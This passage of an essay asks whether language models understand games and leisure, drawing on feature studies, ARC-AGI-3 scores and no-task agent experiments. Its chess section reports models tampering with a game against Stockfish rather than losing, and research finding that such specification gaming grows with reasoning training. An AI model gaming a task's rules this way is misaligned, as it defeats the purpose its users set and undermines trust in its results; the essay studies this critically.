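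For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with human ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. Picking the best of many features inflates these figures a little, but with 751 nouns, chance alone is unlikely to produce correlations that high. Some features matched the human ratings better than Gemma's own ratings did. So at least in these small models, information about the senses was present while they listed properties, even though it had little effect on their answers.

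When the researchers artificially increased a feature's activity, Gemma 3 4B listed more properties of the corresponding kind. The largest increases were 14.7% for social properties and 9.4% for internal states. Like the changes to the board in Othello-GPT, this is evidence that the features can influence the model's output, but not that the model normally uses them the way people use their memories. The researchers treat the result only as a check.

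The features also match their labels only loosely. One that tracked the sensory ratings responded mainly to food, and one for self-motion responded to forceful or momentous events. A feature for food would track sensory ratings simply because food has a taste, a smell and a colour. These results are not evidence that Gemma re-enacts the experience of eating.

### How fair is the comparison?

The students in Ulm read German words, while the models received English translations, which may have different associations. Most of the students were also women in their early twenties, while a model learns from the writing of many kinds of people. These mismatches could explain some odd differences between words, but probably not most of the gap, because the models did just as badly in the second experiment, which used English words and instructions.

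A more obvious worry is that a model coded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed with a human expert on 67% of a sample of 2,077 answers, whereas the two German coders had agreed with each other on 77%. But when a person recoded the answers of three leading models, mean *r* changed by only 0.014 on average. That person may still have applied the categories differently from the coders in Ulm, and nobody recoded the students' answers to check. In the second experiment, the coding model matched existing human labels on 69% of nearly 50,000 answers, slightly more often than two human coders agreed with each other. Coding is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

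The estimated ceiling of 0.97 is harder to believe. Ten students who each list three or four properties produce about 34 properties for a word. If a third of the properties such students give are sensorimotor, and each property is treated as an independent draw, a sample of 34 would typically miss that share by about 8 percentage points. Two panels of ten would often differ by more than that. In the second experiment, about thirty people described each word, and the ceiling calculated from their actual answers was lower, at 0.91. The true ceiling for the German study may be well below 0.97, though it would have to be very low for a score of 0.37 to look human.

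A panel may also be the wrong standard. Ten runs of one model are more like ten answers from the same person than answers from ten people. A student who thinks of leisure as sailing would give sailing answers every time, and might not match her classmates' average very well. Xu and colleagues compared individual people with individual runs of a model, but Chlapanis and colleagues could not do this for the German study because they had no individual answers from it. They had individual answers in their second study, but used them only to calculate how well groups of people agree.

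The example in the prompt might have affected the models too. They saw "sympathy" with the answers "hug, friends, joy, sun", which include exactly one property from each category. The students instead saw "hallucination", with answers such as "colorful", "loud" and "hearing voices". A model that copied the pattern of its example would give a similar mixture of categories for every word, and mean *r* depends on how that mixture changes from word to word. All the models saw the same example and had the same coder, which may partly explain why they resembled one another.

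### A different concept or a different way of answering?

These problems make the gap hard to measure, but it probably exists. Models seem to mention feelings less often than people do, and for different words. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the experiences behind abstract words when a question names them, but don't draw on those experiences as people do when answering freely. They doubt that larger models or better training on text will close the gap, and suggest that new training methods or model designs may be needed.

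A defender of the argument from lived experience can cite this as support. A person asked to write down what comes to mind may remember something, such as an afternoon by a lake. A model has no such memories, so it can only produce words that often appear near "leisure". On this view, the rating task shows only that a model can predict what people would say about leisure, and the property listing task exposes its lack of memories.

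A model may well lack the memories, but they need not be part of the concept. A student writing a dictionary entry for "leisure" would probably leave out the lake too, without having lost the concept. People born blind also list fewer perceptual features of animals, despite what they know about animals. In Shea's terms, property listing mostly measures the images, feelings and associations that come with a concept. It doesn't test whether someone can use the concept to recognise an unfamiliar form of leisure or explain why compulsory recreation isn't very enjoyable.

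Developers also train most models to give helpful answers to strangers, and "hobby" is more helpful than "the smell of my grandfather's boat". Researchers could test this explanation by asking the models to answer as if they were 22-year-old students in Ulm. If the scores rose sharply, the gap would mostly be due to how the models usually answer. Chlapanis and colleagues did not use a prompt like this.

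Even if the scores stayed low, researchers would still need to test whether the missing properties affected what the model could do. A model that never lists "disappointment" for "defeat" might still predict correctly that a player who loses on the last point will usually be more upset than one who never had a chance. If it did badly on such predictions, but better on questions about the words it describes as people do, that would be a reason to think its concept of defeat lacked something that a player's has.

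## Models that play: unfamiliar games and cheating at chess

Early chatbots could explain games much better than they could play them. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Hora de Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. Both models could explain the game and describe the best strategy. At its least random setting, GPT-4 still lost 29% of its games, while a simple search program lost none of 1,000 against the same opponent. Both models sometimes lost by choosing a square that was already full. GPT-4 also hardly ever won at Battleship.

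If a child explained tic-tac-toe perfectly and then drew her cross on top of a nought, we would wonder whether she understood the game. The models were at a disadvantage because the researchers didn't ask them to reason in writing before each move, as current models usually do. But even perfect play would be weak evidence that a model can learn a game it hasn't seen before, because the web is full of advice about tic-tac-toe.

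### Finding out what counts as winning

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, has built a set of new games to test this. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private so that developers can't train models on them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The grid contains no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and the designers tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what the goal is.

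Each game has several levels. The first shows the player roughly how the game works and is easy enough that pressing keys at random may beat it. The designers checked that random play didn't beat any later level in a million steps, so a player has to experiment, guess the rules, work out which outcome is the goal and plan how to reach it.

The models get one hint, since their instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." So ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a model can tell games from other activities, but it does test whether the model can use the word "game". Someone who understands what a game is expects that some outcome will count as success and that the obstacles are there on purpose. The hint is useful only to a player with expectations like these, which a model could have picked up by reading.

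Unlike Othello-GPT's lists of random games, these games also let a learner discover the goal, because reaching it ends the level.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes. If a good human player needs *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model's score is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap on how much it can gain by beating the human. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so that in a game with five levels, level *l* has a weight of *l*/15. A model that beat only the first level of every game, at the human pace, would score 6.7% overall. One that finished everything but took twice as many actions as the person would score 25%.

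ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, though for many games, six or more did. Not every tester solved every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From half a percent to a perfect score

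When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, and newer models did no better that spring, according to its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reports the July breakthrough in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest figures in *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | Score | Software around the model |
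|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | ARC Prize's |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | ARC Prize's |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | With OpenAI's context management |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Probably the provider's |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Probably the provider's |

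A harness is the software around a model that passes it each new grid and controls what it can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress the record of a long game.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had played with the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's score.

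The choice of harness matters so much because a player needs to remember what it has tried. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official software discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's harness, higher than its best score on the standard harness.

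A chess player who lost her train of thought after every move would play worse too, even if she kept notes. Experience in this sense clearly matters to how well a model plays, but the model gets it within a single game, by trying things and seeing what happens. Someone who argues that a model can't learn what a game is without lived experience must mean experience it would need to have before the game starts.

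The number of actions Astra used is better evidence of understanding than the score alone. On the provider's harness, it took fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It couldn't have won in so few actions by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected even a winning model to need far more exploration than a person. Astra's notes also read like those of a player who understood the mechanism. In one game, it wrote a plan in its own shorthand to extend one coloured part to a length of three, pull another back to two, and then shorten the first to one.

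Astra therefore has two of the five abilities to a large extent: taking part and judging new cases. It can play games that no one had described to it and work out what counts as winning.

### Do models lack interactive experience?

NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues on why AI programs struggle with unfamiliar games. Programs that learn by trial and error may become superb at a game after playing it millions of times, but then fail if someone changes the colours or shifts the picture slightly. Programs that plan ahead, like those for chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most video games can't provide. Language models learn from text, not from sequences of game states and actions, so they lack the interactive experience that playing a game needs. When they do well at a famous game, they usually rely on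 software built for that game.

The new scores refute the claim that language models play unfamiliar games badly, at least for games of this kind. The drop from 99.9% to 62.7% slightly supports the point about software, but OpenAI's features weren't built for any particular game, and 62.7% is still a substantial score.

It is harder to tell whether Togelius and colleagues were right that models failed because they lacked interactive experience. Developers now give models practice in game-like environments but publish little about the tasks, and the scores alone don't show whether the newest models practised on similar games. If they practised on thousands of small games, the explanation may have been correct, since the models succeeded after gaining the experience they had lacked. If they practised on nothing similar, their success counts against it.

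ARC Prize has some reason to suspect that models have practised on puzzles like its own. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on its earlier grid puzzles, the model used the puzzles' number code for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. The designers made the new private games unlike the public ones, which makes practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. It would therefore be rash to cite Astra as a player that had learned everything from books.

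Togelius and colleagues also set a higher standard than ARC-AGI-3. They want a system that can learn any new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, which may be tens of hours. Most of ARC Prize's games take people only a few minutes, and a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. Long strategy games against people who adapt to each other would be a different test, as would games that continue while the player thinks.

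A body, or at least quick reactions, seems most likely to matter in real-time play. But failing at such play wouldn't show that a model lacks the concept of a game. Someone whose reactions are too slow for table tennis can still know that it is a game and why letting players catch the ball would spoil it.

### Does practice carry over?

If playing teaches a learner what games are, practice at some games should help with others. The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. The foundation hired researchers to write software for a few of the public games, then tested it on the rest. With a harness from Duke, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. A strategy that people had worked out for some games did not help with the other.

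Skill at puzzles doesn't always carry over to play either. In ARC Prize's two earlier tests, a solver sees a few finished examples of a pattern and applies it to a new grid. The model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on these tests but only 2.55% on the games. Practice may have raised its puzzle scores. Still, a puzzle solver is given well-chosen examples, like a spectator shown selected moments of a match, whereas a player has to decide what to try next. This is modest evidence that playing takes something that examples don't supply, though that may simply be skill at exploring.

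Astra may learn new games quickly because it can turn them into programming, an activity it already knows. Togelius and colleagues suggest that programming is itself a sort of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback, and that models are good at it because they have had so much practice. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it approached a maze with guards by writing a program to find routes, adding rules for combat, modeling the moving patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened.

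None of this shows whether practice improves a model's concept of a game as well as its play. A direct test would train one copy of a model on many games and another on equally demanding work, such as preparing tax returns, then ask both about cases like the trader who buys only companies beginning with Q. If playing is part of how one learns what a game is, the copy trained on games should be better at explaining when the trader is playing. If it only wins more games, practice has improved its skill but not the concept it had already learned from text.

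### Cheating at chess

A model can't cheat at ARC-AGI-3 just by choosing a forbidden move, because the software ignores such moves. The model's play therefore doesn't show whether it would follow the rules if it could break them.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Palisade Research in which models played chess against Stockfish, a strong engine. When reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, faced defeat, they tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack that kind of reasoning, tried something similar only after a hint that normal play wouldn't succeed.

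Suits's *The Grasshopper* suggests a better way to describe these models than to say they don't understand what a game is. Suits distinguishes four kinds of people by whether they accept a game's rules and whether they accept its goal.

| | Accepts the goal | Does not accept the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the rules | Player | Trifler |
| Does not accept the rules | Cheat | Spoilsport |

A trifler might make legal chess moves just to arrange his pieces in a pretty pattern, with no interest in checkmate. The program that generated random Othello games behaved a little like this. A cheat wants to win and moves your bishop when you aren't looking, while a spoilsport tips the board over.

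A cheat may know exactly what a game is. She has to know which moves the rules forbid, and she usually has to realise that her win will impress people only if they think she kept to the rules. But she lacks the lusory attitude, the acceptance of rules because they make the game possible. So tampering isn't evidence that a model lacks the concept of a game. A model that didn't know the rules of chess would be more likely to break them by accident, as GPT-4 broke the rules of tic-tac-toe.

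"Cheat" may still be the wrong word for what the models do. In Suits's story of the two men on the road, the one who is late for a concert doesn't cheat by going through B, because he was never in the race. A model told to beat an engine may likewise treat the win as a job to get done. It would then see the rules of chess only as obstacles to that job.

One could test this by checking whether a model hides what it has done, since a cheat normally has something to hide and the man on his way to the concert does not. One could also remind the model that this is a game of chess and see whether it goes back to legal moves. Someone who had misunderstood what was wanted would do so, and an honest player who had given in to temptation might too, but a determined cheat would try to hide the cheating better.

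The cheating in the chess study is an example of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that this behavior persists in reasoning models from all the leading AI companies. Reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason increases it substantially, and greater reasoning effort also increases it. The extra reasoning seems to help models find loopholes, which suggests that they don't break rules out of carelessness.

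It is unclear from the study how much of this behaviour comes from training that happened to reward exploiting loopholes. A model that earned high scores that way would be like someone who had learned chess in a club where everybody cheats, with a long history of play but very little of the lusory attitude. If a machine needs to play in order to understand games, it should practise where exploiting loopholes isn't rewarded. But in most of the study's test environments at least one model seldom exploited the loopholes, so the habit isn't inevitable in such machines.

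### What evidence could show the lusory attitude?

A model that never cheats may not have the attitude either. It may keep to the rules because its developers penalised tampering, or because it follows whatever instructions it is given. Having the attitude depends on why the model keeps to the rules, so a good test would look for behaviour that differs depending on the reason.

Suppose a model has to put fifteen numbered tiles in order. In one version the tiles belong to a sliding puzzle, and in the other they label crates that a warehouse needs in order by noon. In both versions the model can slide the tiles or lift them out and put them back, and nobody tells it which to do. Someone with the lusory attitude would slide the tiles in the puzzle and lift them in the warehouse. A model optimizing only for the final order would lift them both times, while an overcautious one might slide them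 both times.

One objection is that a model could copy what it has read about people doing puzzles. An unfamiliar game would make copying harder, but the model could still reason that people don't usually ask for a puzzle to get the pieces sorted. It would then know a good deal about games, since it would understand the attitude well enough to act on it, without necessarily having the attitude itself.

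A second test could use a puzzle that turns out to be far too easy. Someone who only wants to finish has no reason to complain, but someone who accepts obstacles for the sake of the game might propose a harder version. A chatbot might also propose one, though, because its training rewarded it for pleasing users. The proposal would be more convincing if no user were present and the model then played the harder version itself.

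Researchers could also look inside the model, as they did with Othello-GPT. They might find activity that distinguishes rules that make a game possible from rules that someone has merely imposed, such as a ban on shoes indoors. If altering that activity made the model lift the tiles out of the puzzle but still obey the ban, it had probably been sliding them for the reason Suits describes. This would be much better evidence than the model's own account of its motives, though it wouldn't show that the model enjoyed the puzzle.

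## Leisure: what models do when they are given no task

An accountant who spends Saturday digging a flower bed is at leisure, while the hired gardener digging next door is at work, though their movements may be exactly the same. Leisure has no rules that a learner could recognise it by, as it often can with a game. Whether digging counts as leisure depends on what else the digger has to do and why she is digging instead.

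### What counts as leisure

Researchers who run time-use surveys need a definition of leisure they can apply to thousands of diaries. They usually take the whole day, subtract paid work, housework, care for others, sleep and washing, and count the rest as free time. A model could easily learn this procedure from a coding manual. But the procedure counts an unemployed man's empty afternoons as leisure even if he badly wants a job, and it may exclude an accountant's Saturday gardening if the coders file that under housework.

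In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we are busy in order to have leisure, as we make war in order to live in peace. In the *Politics*, he distinguishes leisure from amusement, which he regards as a medicine for people tired by work. He thinks leisure is for activities worth choosing for their own sake, and he ranks contemplation highest. The German philosopher Josef Pieper revived this view in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948). Pieper thought of leisure as an attitude of calm openness to the world, which a holiday doesn't guarantee, and he considered rest that only prepares someone for more work to be part of work.

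The historian Johan Huizinga described play in similar terms in *Homo Ludens* (1938). People enter into it freely, it has its own time, place and rules, and it brings no material profit.

Suits went further and argued that playing games is what would remain in a world without need. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) describes the utopia in *The Grasshopper*, where machines read people's minds and grant every wish. Anyone who wants a house only has to think of one, and nobody has to do anything to get something else. According to Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), the Grasshopper argues that the bored Utopians will have no choice but to turn to games. Some will go back to carpentry and bricklaying because they take skill, as the New Statesman essay explains, and building a house the hard way will then be a game.

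The essay replies that pleasure, understanding and love are human goods too, alongside achievement. Two Utopians who talk all evening because they like each other are not overcoming unnecessary obstacles. Suits also has to assume that someone could invent enough good games to fill a life. In *Utopia, “Game-Playing,” and Formalism*, Antunes finds that the utopia rests on the same formalism as Suits's account of games, so anyone who doubts that rules and obstacles capture what matters in games has reason to doubt the utopia too.

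Like Suits's Utopians, a language model has no material needs to work for. But Suits's argument depends on the Utopians being bored, because a Utopian who was content to sit still would have no reason to play.

### Does leisure need a life?

A sceptic can say that a model between tasks is idle but not at leisure, because it lacks the things that make free time matter to a person. A nurse values a free evening because she is tired, her father would like a visit, and she won't have many such evenings. A model answers its thousandth question as readily as its first, has no father to visit, and loses nothing by waiting.

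This argument is persuasive if leisure is time left over from other demands, but less so on Aristotle's account. He thought the gods contemplate, though they neither tire nor have jobs to do. On his view, the nurse's tiredness helps explain why she values the evening, but the evening is leisure because of what she does with it.

If the sceptic is right, a model has no leisure of its own, but it may still know what leisure is for people. The mother of newborn twins knows very well what leisure is, though she may not have had a free hour for months. A toddler on a beach has nothing but free time and couldn't explain the idea.

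Like the hockey fans who had never played, the mother has related experience to draw on, since she remembers free evenings and is extremely tired. Her case therefore can't prove that the two kinds of knowledge can be completely separated.

Suppose the nurse's manager invites the staff to go bowling after a night shift. To judge whether this is leisure for her, one needs to know whether she can refuse without annoying the manager, how long she has been awake, and whether she likes bowling. These are all facts about the nurse, and people write about such evenings at length.

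A harder case is a man who watches a film with his phone beside him in case his boss calls. People would disagree about whether he is at leisure, and many would decide by imagining how the evening feels. A model has to rely on other people's reports of such feelings, and models mention feelings less often than people do when they describe abstract words. If models agreed with people about the bowling but not about the film, that would be evidence that having leisure teaches something that reading about it does not.

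### Eighteen runs without a task

A few researchers have left models without a task to see what they do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. In each run, the software called the model ten times in a row and passed its closing notes from one cycle to the next. The model could store memories and message a human operator, who answered briefly, but it couldn't run code. Szeider told the model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, and ended the instructions with "Enjoy!"

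Szeider sorted the runs by what the model mainly did.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 recalled what it knew about ant colonies and invented a search algorithm in which ants also leave a scent that repels other ants. It wrote the program but couldn't run it, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. Gemini wrongly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle. No model asked for more abilities or complained about the ones it had.

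None of the three groups of models rested. o3 seemed to keep working even without a task, and Pieper would hardly have called its runs leisure. But the instructions also described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore, so doing nothing would have meant disobeying them.

One Opus run is relevant to the sceptic's point about time. After the operator mentioned being mortal, the model concluded that wasted cycles could not be recovered and that "Scarcity creates significance," which is close to what the sceptic says about the nurse. The model could evidently produce this thought when given a cue, but that doesn't show that its own cycles mattered to it.

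Asking the models whether they experienced anything doesn't help, because their answers disagree. Szeider had all six models rate every run from 1 (no experience) to 10 (experience as rich as a person's). GPT-5 rated its own runs 1.0 on average, and Sonnet rated its own 8.3. Different models' ratings of the same run could range from 1 to 9.

### Free time and tedious work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten developers. They first asked each model to write 20 essays on topics of its choice. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". The most common topics were memory and attention, and others included silence, stillness and aimlessness.

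The researchers then told the models they had some free time and gave them a terminal and web access for up to ten turns. Here the models differed more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run simple simulations such as Conway's Game of Life, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused by the tools and quit early.

Wang and colleagues also report that models seek "leisure", in a special sense of the word. They had a model turn the free essays into 20 questions that might have prompted them, such as one asking what is so special about fungi. Each model then chose between pairs of questions, including 180 that people had posted on the website Quora, and had to answer the one it picked. From the choices the researchers calculated a score for each type of question. If one type scores *d* points more than another, the model should pick it with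 probability

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A type with a 600-point lead over another is preferred about 97% of the time, and the gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types was usually larger than 600 points. Nearly every model's favourite type was the "leisure" questions.

The questions models choose to answer are consistent with what they write when given no task, but answering a question about fungi on request is still a task. The models may also have chosen the "leisure" questions for their style, since a language model wrote all of them and people wrote all the others.

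Another of their experiments comes closer to the contrast between work and leisure. Models chose between a short and a long version of the same job and then had to do it. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative jobs required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and the difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

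The models' choices show that the distinction between tedium and free time affects what they do as well as what they say. They don't show that models find tedium unpleasant, as a person who avoids it usually does. The models in these experiments didn't have to give anything up for free time, so a useful next test would require extra work for it. If a model would sort 80 more words to get an hour to itself, free time would have some value for it, at least in the economist's sense.

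For the welfare assessment in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had models choose between pairs from 3,600 invented tasks, according to the summary *Task Preferences*. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether models preferred it. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any earlier model tested, and it was the first to clearly prefer tasks that let it explore on its own. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found few surprises in the welfare assessment of a newer model, Mythos 5.2. People who love their jobs often like hard, independent work too, so these results are better evidence about what models prefer as work than about leisure.

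### Thirty hours on an island

In the richest experiment, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 simulated bodies on separate copies of an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Each had thirty hours and no task. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but the agent kept its notes.

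The agents built towers, climbed hills and tested the physics of their world. One spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled with the rock. Another drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including an anchor and then a sailboat to go with it. A third made a rule that it must not touch the ground and hopped around a circle of eight cubes.

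Hopping from cube to cube is an unnecessary obstacle of the kind Suits had in mind. The best evidence of the lusory attitude comes from an agent that had recorded a juggling marathon of 50 catches. It checked the timing, found that the cube had never really left its hands, cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules. There was no user to please, and if the agent had only wanted a record, it could have kept the one it had. It may still have been copying how honest players behave in stories.

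The sailboat fits Suits's account less well, because drawing a figure in cubes need not be a game, and the agents did a great deal of such drawing. They had no task and no needs to meet, yet games were only part of what they did.

The agents also rested, or at least stopped. After building a spiral galaxy, one wrote "Resting on the edge of my galaxy" and then answered each prompt with a single full stop. The software discouraged this by sending any agent that stopped the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly restarts partly because agents otherwise became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. This looks a little like getting tired, with the restarts serving as sleep. A time-use survey would count the idle time as leisure, but the researchers treated it as a fault to be fixed.

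The set-up encouraged play in other ways. The agents' instructions described them as curious and easily bored, which gave them the motive that Suits's Utopians need. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that description and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But those five still had the same island, with cubes, a ring and a rock, which are much like the things one would give a child to play with. One Claude model labelled the activities, and another scored how playful they were.

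Models did less interesting things when *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave them open-ended instructions in public service settings. They produced something or chose their own task in anywhere from 0% of runs (Gemma 3 12B) to 90% (Apertus 8B), though much of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. Claude Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. In one typical run, Llama 3.1 8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folder contents. These models are older or smaller than Opus 4.7, so the duller setting may not be the cause.

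### Are the models repeating what people write about free time?

Szeider thinks that training on human text is the most plausible explanation of what his agents did. There is plenty of support for this on the island, where bowling, constellations and a memorial to a lost ring all come from human life.

But the agents also learned from experience on the island. Six of them discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the island's designers didn't know. When the researchers erased this discovery from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest hill. The agents may have got ideas about what to try from their reading, but they couldn't have learned the result from any text about free time.

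Training on human text can't easily explain why the models differ so much, either. Developers train their models on broadly similar writing, yet GPT-5 always started a project and Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. On the island, the range of activities was much narrower for agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 than for the Claude agents. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also found that each model had its own way of choosing goals and that none matched the full range of human exploration.

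Later training probably accounts for much of this. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character the company wants its models to have, and the company says the document directly shapes their behaviour. A model trained to be curious will probably look curious when it has no task. Wang and colleagues doubt that deliberate training explains the dislike of tedium, since developers want models that will do tedious work. But they had no access to the models as they were before later training, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from the text the models first learned from.

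If the models are mostly repeating what people write about free time, there is less reason to think they have any leisure of their own, but they may still know what leisure is for people. For example, an agent that sets up a bowling alley when it has no task has learned at least one thing people do in their free time.
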